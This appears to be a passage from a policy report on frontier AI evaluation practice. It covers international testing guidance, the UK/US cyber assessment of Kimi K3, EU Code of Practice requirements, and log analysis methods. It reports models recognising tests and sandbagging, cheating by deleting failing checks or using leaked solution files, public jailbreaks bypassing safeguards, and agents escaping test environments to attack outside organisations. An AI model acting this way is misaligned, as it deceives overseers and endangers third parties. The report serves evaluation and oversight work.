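The Network advises testers to look for passages in which a model mentions being tested, report them with the results, and discuss how far they undermine the findings. Testers can scan large numbers of transcripts with keyword searches or a second language model, after checking the scanner against human readings. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The Network says that measuring this unstated awareness is still a research problem, so a transcript that doesn't mention testing is only weak evidence that the model thought the task was real.

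Models can also take shortcuts, such as searching for the benchmark's answers online, deleting a check that their program fails, or using a solution file left in the test environment. Cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it prevents the first. Testers have to read transcripts to catch the others, because the shortcuts don't lower the score.

### What the guidance leaves out

Most of these shortcuts are open only to agents, and the Network excluded agent tests from the document, although it says that much of the advice applies to them. It left out several other kinds of test as well. The effect is clearest for a single danger, such as a model that could help with computer intrusion:

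| What a government might ask | Kind of test | Covered in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know how common software flaws work? | Automated questions | Yes |
| Can it break into a simulated network by itself? | Agent test | No |
| Can it do the work to a professional standard? | Expert assessment | No |
| Can a user get round its refusals? | Safeguard test | No |
| Does it attack systems that nobody told it to attack? | Propensity test, which measures how a model tends to behave | No |
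| Does a beginner get further with it than with a search engine? | Human uplift study | No |

The guidance also doesn't explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. Suppose a tester follows all the advice and finds that a model correctly answers 80 per cent of the questions about software flaws. The government would know that the score was carefully measured and repeatable, but not whether it was alarming. To judge that, the government would need at least some of the tests in the other rows, and would have to decide how much risk it would accept.

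The guidance does not cover writing new tests, which is especially awkward for frontier models. The Network's one piece of advice specifically for people who test these models is to make sure that a benchmark is not saturated. A tester who finds that all the suitable public benchmarks are saturated would have to write a harder one without help from the guidance.

Starting with a narrow document is reasonable. The Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new testing bodies run, and it refers readers to other guides for agents and for uplift studies. Keeping logs and separating tuning questions from final ones are sensible in any kind of test. Some of the intended readers, such as firms that help businesses and governments decide whether to adopt AI, may never need to test a model for weapons knowledge. For the most serious frontier risks, though, the July document mainly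 explains how to do the easiest part of the work properly.

UK AISI says the members will next work on further best practices, especially for agents. They may come under pressure to move quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on international technical standards for frontier AI, and proposed the network of national safety institutes as one way to do it, according to Segye Ilbo's *핀란드 등 20개국, AI 통제 글로벌 감독 체계 촉구*. Such standards would have to cover agents and safeguards, and the Network has not yet published agreed guidance on either.

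### Testing the whole system

People usually use a model through a product that connects it to documents, filters, tools and a memory of earlier conversations. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains how the effects of the same weakness depend on the product. A model that invents things may make up a historical fact when used on its own. In a customer-service chatbot, it may make up a refund policy, and in an agent with access to payments, it may send the wrong refund.

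Singapore's institute wants the test to resemble real use as closely as possible. Testers should reach the system the way its users do, with the same filters switched on, and the tools should respond as they would in normal use. Testers should also isolate the test so that it can't touch live accounts. The questions should come from the system's work. For a tool that writes medical notes, summarizing conversations between doctors and patients is a better test than answering multiple-choice questions about medicine.

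Scoring also has to suit the system. A refund agent, for example, might be expected to look up the order, check the policy and then pay. If the company requires that sequence, testers should check that the agent followed it. If the agent is free to decide how to do the task, they should check whether the right customer received the right amount. But checking only the payment would miss an agent that never read the policy and paid correctly by chance. Singapore AISI therefore recommends measuring both the outcome and how the agent reached it, and comparing what the agent did with what it claims to have done.

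Such tests have no universal pass mark, so the institute proposes two substitutes. Testers can list failures that they will not accept, however rarely they occur, such as paying money to a stranger, and require the developer to fix each one and test again. For everything else, they can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

System tests are closer to the harm people might suffer, but their results are as hard to compare as those of NIST's tailored assessments. Singapore's institute acknowledges this and calls for shared reporting standards. The Network's rule for models would only partly help, because two testers who graded answers the same way would still be grading answers to different questions.

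### Testing on a small budget

Following all this advice costs money. A careful tester runs each question several times, tunes the prompt, pays people to check the judge and reads the transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it does not know which steps a tester with few resources should prioritize, or whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice.

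France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) wrote *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* According to UK AISI, the institute recommends that testers start from the decision the test will inform, and ask who will make it and which results would change it. For example, if a company will reject a chatbot that leaks customers' data, however well it writes, a tester with one week should spend it testing for leaks.

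The French institute INESIA also suggests starting with light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look. Light tests work well for common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If a chatbot leaks data in one conversation out of five, 20 test conversations will almost certainly reveal it. If it leaks data in 2 per cent of conversations, there is a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 conversations will show no leak, and a tester would need about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. INESIA asks testers to state the limits of their work in the report. After a light test that found nothing, the most useful limit to state is how common a failure could be without the test finding it.

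## Joint British and American tests of single models

On 23 July 2026, the day it announced the Network's new guidance, UK AISI published the results of a joint test with CAISI. The test covered a single model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The two institutes merged their results, whereas each had reported its own when they jointly tested two American models in 2024.

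### An exploit ladder and a simulated network

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a vulnerability and tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

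ExploitBench measures how far the model gets in exploiting a software flaw. At the lower levels, it reaches the faulty code and makes it crash. At higher levels, it reads and writes the program's memory at will. At the highest level, arbitrary code execution, it can run any command on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, scored 24.4. The American models reached the top rung on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never did, so its whole score must have come from the lower rungs. It might still be able to reach the top rung occasionally, because a model that could do so on 7 per cent of such vulnerabilities would miss it on all 41 about one time in twenty (0.93⁴¹).

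The second test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's true success rate precisely, and the Wilson interval runs from about 2 to 40 per cent.

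UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it is given a way in. They add that the simulation is easier than a real network in some ways, because nobody defends it, the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path through it. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

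### The limits of the comparison

The institutes call their findings preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. This limited testing affects their chart of overall cyber capability. The chart combines results from many tasks, using a method similar to the mixed model in NIST's statistical report. A model 400 points above another on the chart has ten times the odds of solving a task. If Kimi K3 had an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would solve that task about 91 per cent of the time.

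Kimi K3's position on the chart is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on a wider range of tasks. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval, but this can't fully correct for the narrow evidence. If Kimi K3 happens to be unusually weak at attacking browsers, the chart will understate its ability at other tasks.

In their text, the institutes name GLM-5.2 but give only averages for "the most cyber-capable" American models, which they don't name, so a reader can't tell whether Kimi K3 trails all of them by a similar distance or is close to the weakest.

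The institutes also tested the American models with the developers' safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for comparing maximum capability because refusals would have lowered the American scores. The public versions have those safeguards switched on, so a criminal may get more help from Kimi K3, which scores 32 per cent and does not refuse, than from a model that could score 76 per cent but refuses. Checking this would require testing the American models with their safeguards on, and the institutes report no such scores.

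The network test's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt may matter too. *More compute, more capability*, a post in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, reports that raising such limits changes both an agent's measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The institutes do not report whether Kimi K3 was still advancing when it ran out of tokens.

### What an outsider could repeat

The institutes say they used public and private benchmarks. ExploitBench is public, so The Last Ones is presumably the private one. They attribute every result to "UK AISI / CAISI", and the assessment does not confirm which institute did what. UK AISI may have supplied the network, since it had already written about tests on cyber ranges built for it, and CAISI may have done the statistics, since the charts are credited to it. If a score looks wrong, an outsider won't know which institute's code to ask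 about, or whether the other institute checked it.

At first, nobody outside Moonshot could run their own copy of Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the weights, the numbers that make up the model, until 27 July. The institutes published four days earlier, so they probably accessed the model through a hosted service. Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

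An outsider with enough computing power can therefore run Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and compare the score with the institutes' 32.2 per cent. A different score would be hard to interpret, because the institutes do not give their prompts, tools or token limit for this benchmark. They give the token limit and the number of attempts for the network test, but an outsider would need the network to repeat it. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests of the American models, because they do not know which models were used and cannot switch off their safeguards.

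The institutes updated their page on 12 August, after the planned release of the weights, but did not say what they had changed. Following the Network's advice to number each version of an evaluation would have helped here.

### How the institutes divided the work in 2024

The earlier joint tests were easier to follow. Before release, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and reported them under separate headings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Claude exercise "parallel" testing, which is more accurate than "joint".

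| Subject | Institute | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US | 40 public (Cybench) | 32.5% | 45% |
| Cyber, apprentice level | UK | Public and private | 36% | 36% or 46% |
| Biology | US | Public (LAB-Bench) | Published | Published |
| Biology | UK | Not published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Improving an AI model | US | Public (MLAgentBench) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | Private | 66% | 50% |
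| Safeguards | Both | Public jailbreaks, plus private ones in Britain | Often broken | Not covered |

The American institute relied on public benchmarks, so outsiders could repeat much of its work, while the British institute used both public tasks and private ones of its own. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that private tasks can imitate specific kinds of misuse and are less likely to be in a model's training data. Claude did slightly worse on the British institute's 32 private cyber tasks than on the 15 public ones, which could be a sign that some public tasks had appeared in its training data. But the two sets were small and differed in content, and the experts who rated the tasks' difficulty knew which were public, so the institute drew no firm conclusion.

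Claude's score in the American cyber tests depends heavily on how successes are counted. It solved 13 of the 40 Cybench tasks (32.5 per cent) at least once in ten attempts, but only 26.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded. It solved one of the 13 tasks in just two of its ten attempts. The best of the other models scored 35 per cent, one task more than Claude.

o1's score on Britain's apprentice-level cyber tasks is uncertain. The technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46 per cent, level with the best other model. The online summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36 per cent, ten points behind that model. The Claude test had only 14 tasks at this level, each worth about 7 points. At that size, a ten-point difference is one or two tasks, but it changes o1's ranking.

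Scores also differed between the two exercises. In November Claude scored 57 per cent on MLAgentBench, where 0 is an unimproved model and 100 is the best human result. In December the best model compared with o1 scored 49 per cent. The institutes listed the same version of Claude among the comparison models. If the American team included it in this test, its score had fallen by at least eight points in a month. The team may have changed its tasks or its agent, since both institutes adapted their agents to o1. The November test had as few as nine tasks, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

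The two institutes did not report running the same test on the same model, so neither could catch the other's mistakes in the way the 2024 pilot caught Singapore's. Dividing the work did give them broader coverage. It is unclear from the Kimi K3 assessment whether they divided the work or repeated it.

### Permission, or open weights

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access to them, but they need the developer's consent to test unreleased models. CAISI reached voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That month, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It had signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

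Under such agreements, a developer can give an institute early access and also switch off its safeguards for the testers, as the American comparison in the Kimi K3 assessment required. But the developer decides how long the testers have and which version they get. OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, and warned that a better-prepared version might score higher on many tests.

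The developers saw the 2024 findings before releasing their models. The institutes published their Claude results four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and their o1 results 13 days after OpenAI's release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both mention the institutes' tests, but the *o1 System Card* leaves out the results. The institutes stated that nobody should read the findings in either joint report as showing whether a model was safe or fit to release.

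According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly available jailbreaks bypassed the model's safeguards in most of the American tests, and British testers could also routinely bypass them. Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and their published findings do not cover what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

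Testers need no agreement with the developer when a model's weights are open, as Llama's were in the 2024 pilot, and they can also try to remove its safeguards. The drawback is that a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the institutes had found something alarming in Kimi K3, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to withhold the weights, with no agreement to rely on.

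### A shared way to read logs

When two institutes test a model together, they also need to agree on what its logs show. Staff from UK AISI, CAISI and five other organisations worked on a method for this. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes the method with a worked example. Of the paper's 20 authors, 12 are at UK AISI and one is at CAISI.

In this method, the tester first decides what the analysis is for, collects the logs in a database and reads some of them by hand. The tester then turns the general question into one with observable signs, and builds a "scanner" that searches the logs for them automatically. Finally, the tester checks the scanner against human judgement and analyses the results statistically.

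In the example, an agent did worse than expected on Cybench. The team read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent was declining important steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that the models had phrased differently. So they had a language model read each transcript from start to finish and sort it into one of four groups:

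- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never tries

The scanner needed the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the team had to make the instructions clearer.

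A poor scanner can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 400 attempts, or 15 per cent, and critically refuses 100. Leaving out the refusals, it solved 60 of 300, or 20 per cent. A second institute whose keyword search found only 20 of those refusals would report 60 of 380, or about 16 per cent. The two would disagree about the agent's ability although they had the same logs. (Both figures are rough, since an agent may refuse the hard tasks more often than the easy ones.)

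Dubois and colleagues therefore want people to label a sample of logs without seeing the scanner's results. The sample should include logs that the scanner did not flag, so that people can find what it missed. If testers replace the language model behind the scanner, they should validate the scanner again. Two institutes could follow all these steps and still build different scanners, so they would have to share the scanner as well as the method to get comparable results.

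Refusals were apparently not a problem with Kimi K3, but cheating might have been. Two days before the assessment came out, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Kimi K3 assessment does not mention searching the logs for shortcuts, so readers can't tell whether cheating raised any of the scores.

### Testing a rival's model

Both institutes are government bodies, and the United States is competing with China in AI. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, cited the Kimi K3 assessment online as a sign that the United States still leads, and called it CAISI's report. The South China Morning Post covered the assessment under the heading "Tech War" in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

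It isn't obvious which result would have suited Washington. A low score would support the claim that America is ahead, while a high one would support restrictions on Chinese models. The institutes' findings could support either position, since they found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders but would help with attacks. They also reported findings that complicate the claim of an American lead, such as the completed network attack and the model's lead over earlier open models. Their main benchmark came from a university, not from either government.

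The stronger reasons for doubt are technical. In 2024 the institutes said that they had tuned their agents mainly for Claude, and that this could create arbitrary gaps between models. They had only a week with Kimi K3 and do not say how much effort they put into getting good results from it. A team that knows American models well could underrate a Chinese one without any political motive.

Moonshot might have spotted such a problem. The institutes showed Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before release in 2024, but they do not mention consulting Moonshot, and their assessment includes no reply from it. Publishing the ExploitBench settings and transcripts would make the result more credible than a statement of neutrality would, because testers in any country could then check the Chinese half of the comparison.

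China has testers who could do this. Several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A national standards committee, TC260, has also issued a broader safety governance framework, which it revised in September 2025. China's planned state-led benchmark would add a common test.

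China is not a member of the Network, so its testers do not take part in the joint exercises where institutes compare code and logs. They also lack the access that CAISI's agreements provide. A Chinese institute could repeat the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but it would have to test the public versions of the American models, with the safeguards on.

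## The European Union's code: guidelines with legal force

The European Union legally requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, whereas British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. The detailed guidelines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, as is following the American draft AI 800-2, but developers who don't sign must still obey the underlying law.

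### Thirteen experts and a thousand stakeholders

The Commission left the drafting to 13 independent experts. They took comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine chairs and vice-chairs from three of the four working groups led work on the safety chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

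The chairs presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and gave participants until 28 November to comment in writing. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, measurable signs that a company is keeping a commitment, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. It had 16 commitments for developers of the most powerful models, while the final Code's chapter for these developers has ten. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the Code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the legal duties took effect.

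### What signing changes

The AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Companies that don't follow the Code may meet these duties by other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The advantage of signing is that the Commission then focuses on whether the company keeps to the Code (European Commission, 2025). But the chapter itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A harmonised standard would protect companies better, because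 following one brings a presumption of conformity. The Future of Life Institute does not expect European standards for these models before August 2027 (*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Moonshot AI were not on the list. Several signatories are small firms that the safety chapter may never affect, because it covers only models with systemic risk.

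### Five requirements and one cyber benchmark

Signatories promise to assess four dangers for every such model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must complete a full assessment before release, and its evaluations have to meet the requirements in Appendix 3. Lighter tests during development do not. The main requirements are:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as possible for the test setting and free of errors in method.
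- External validity: the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.
- Elicitation: testers get at least as much out of the model as the people who might misuse it could.
- Independent external evaluation: qualified outsiders also test the model. They must not depend on the developer financially or in any other way, and the developer must not control their conclusions.

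Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, with its safeguards switched off and one attempt per task. The model solves 40. The developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches 50, so it plans to release this one without them. An outside evaluator then runs the benchmark four more times:

| Outsider's run | Tasks solved | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
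| Same code and settings | 41 | The developer's result is reproducible |
| Eight faulty tasks repaired | 46 | The original test had a flaw in its internal validity |
| Better tools and five attempts per task as well | 61 | The developer had not elicited the model's full ability |
| The same again, with safeguards on | 12 | The safeguards block most of the attacks in the test |

On its own, the exact repeat would have falsely reassured everyone. It confirmed that the developer had reported its test honestly, but it also reproduced the broken tasks and the weak elicitation. An outsider therefore needs time to repeat the developer's test and then try to improve on it. Starting with the last run would have been just as misleading, because a score of 12 is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

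None of the four runs shows whether the results would hold in the real world. The benchmark may have no defenders watching for an attack, or the model may be told that a flaw exists. Samwald and colleagues suggest that signatories document how the test environment differs from the real world and vary the environments. A developer could do both and still not know whether a criminal could use a model that completes 61 of 100 tasks to break into a hospital's computer systems.

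Signatories also have to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by recognizing a test and deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When signatories compare a result with their risk limits, they have to add a safety margin for weak elicitation and other uncertainties, but they choose both the limits and the margin themselves. In the example, a margin of ten points would have brought the developer's 40 up to the limit of 50.

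These requirements improve each developer's tests, but they don't make scores comparable across developers, because signatories can choose their own benchmarks, token limits and numbers of attempts.

The Code is more concrete about resources. It says that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and that testers should have enough computing power to repeat runs and enough engineering support to fix bugs. Suitable experts might hold a doctorate, have developed a widely used evaluation method or have done three years of relevant work.

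A developer can release a model without external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, which mainly helps with small updates. The second is when it searches for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

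### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, receives far more than the public does.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | Full text within five business days of internal approval | Summary, where necessary |
| Model Report, covering risks, tests and safeguards | Full text by the release date | Summary, where necessary |
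| Test results | All results relevant to the risks, with methods, scoring and elicitation | High-level description |
| Model inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | Nothing required |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards |

Signatories have to publish summaries only "where necessary", meaning only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. This gives companies considerable discretion, and a company could comply without publishing any scores. Outside evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement, so the public may learn more from their reports than from the developer's summary. The Code has no intermediate level of disclosure for vetted researchers who are not testing the model.

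The five samples are meant to help others interpret the results independently, but they are a weak check on a large test. If eight tasks out of 100 are faulty, five random samples will miss all eight about 65 per cent of the time. The AI Office would need about 30 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty task. It can ask for that many if it has reason to be suspicious and enough staff to read the transcripts.

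A company may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report at once. The interim report has to justify the release but can leave out the detailed test results, so the Commission could receive those results three weeks after the public starts using the model. For its most capable models, a company generally has to update the Model Report at least every six months.

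Signatories also report serious incidents. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### How far inside the model an evaluator can look

After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and may delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

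Evaluators should have "adequate" access to the model for tests before release. The Code lists what this may include, from the model's written reasoning to its internal calculations, but doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each type of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to address this omission. The last column applies these levels to the cyber benchmark.

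| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and minimal background information | Whether the model solves the tasks and, if the reasoning is visible, whether it failed or held back |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next token, and substantial information | How close the model came to a correct step, and whether the developer's own tests have blind spots |
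| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internals, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | Whether more training brings out hacking skills that no prompt did |

The time allowed for testing is a separate part of access. Charnock and colleagues report that the independent evaluator Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with white-box access for four days may learn less than one with black-box access for a month.

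The three levels are meant to correspond to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The lowest level, AL1, matches its standard least well. The paper recommends it for minor updates and low-risk models, but many of those don't need external evaluation. Where the Code requires outside evaluators, it also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which may be hard to achieve if evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies.

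Deeper access creates risks for developers. An evaluator can use token probabilities to work out a model's size, and could use a version without safeguards to carry out a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. For example, a company could let evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface without handing over the weights, or have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Both take staff time, and according to the paper, some of the technical tools are not yet efficient enough for very large models.

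### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

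The AI Office sent its first requests for information within the month, but accounts of them differ. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes them as legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their heading as "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he may have seen the letters. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

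Many of the letters were about copyright. Others contained questions for developers of the most advanced models about how they had used outside experts to test the models and how they monitored them after release. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called both outside testing and monitoring after release obligations under the AI Act. The detailed requirement for outside testers, with its two exceptions, is in the voluntary Code, so a company that has not signed the Code might dispute her reading.

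The AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies when it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. These concerned agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the two companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

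It is unclear how far the Act applies to these incidents, because they happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules to the test phase, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under that reading, whether the Act covers a careless test could depend on what the agent reached. Signatories have less room to object, since they promised to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

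The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. According to etailment, it is building secure test environments and has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. Bengio, who helped write the Code, is on the panel.

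Guidance on outside testers is at an early stage. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on how to judge their qualifications and independence. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, presumably those in which outsiders work inside a developer. By late November the Commission did not appear to have published a test protocol or the results of any evaluation of its own. Its staff took part in the Network's 2025 cyber tests, so it has some practical experience.

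### Is the science ready for a legal code?

The main objection to legal backing is that nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, so a law could lock in methods that soon prove to be poor. Even sympathetic researchers have been cautious. Two months before the Code appeared, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offered a provisional list of practices that might promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the same three qualities that Appendix 3 requires.

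The drafters largely avoided this danger by fixing the aims of testing and leaving the methods open. Signatories must use the "state of the art", which changes as the science does, but may use an unusual method if it works at least as well. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs also asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates.

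This flexibility creates uncertainty. A developer can't be sure in advance that its method will count as state of the art, and the AI Office may find it hard to prove that it doesn't. Performance indicators would have helped both, but they would have become outdated sooner than the rest of the Code. The Commission could reduce the problem without rewriting the Code by publishing a few common tests for developers to run alongside their own. It could compare the resulting scores and replace the tests when they became too easy.

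Companies have also complained that the EU's digital rules are too burdensome. A full assessment takes weeks of expert work, and the Model Report adds to that work. But the chairs who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and those companies are among the richest in the industry. Smaller firms can send less detailed reports, and no company has to repeat an assessment that is still valid.

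That assumption may not last. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to challenge it. If it does neither, the complaint about burden will be much stronger, because firms with unremarkable models would have to go through a process designed for the most dangerous ones.

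Enforcement also requires the AI Office to have enough experts to properly check the unredacted reports it receives. The chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and pointed out that UK AISI had recruited leading researchers without having any regulation to enforce.

The strongest argument for legal backing is that it lets a regulator act when a developer does not want to cooperate. While a voluntary institute can only repeat its request, the AI Office can demand the test records, run an evaluation and fine a company that obstructs it. The November questions were a modest use of these powers, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not dismiss them as easily as a request from an institute that cannot fine them.

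### Audits in Illinois and California

American states have approached outside scrutiny through audits. Illinois has put audit duties into law. California legislators have focused on the auditors. As introduced in 2025, the bill AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models.

An audit can be narrower than the external evaluation in Appendix 3. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan can work from documents and interviews. In the hacking example, that auditor would find that the developer had planned a test, run it and correctly recorded a score of 40. To find the score of 61, someone would have to test the model again with better tools and more attempts.

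## Reporting biological-risk tests: what to publish and what to withhold

Developers that sign the European code send their full test results to the AI Office, but they largely decide what to tell everyone else. That decision is hardest for tests of biological risk. Most frontier developers now run private biosecurity evaluations, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A report on such a test lets outsiders check whether a model is as safe as its developer claims, but it could also show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it.

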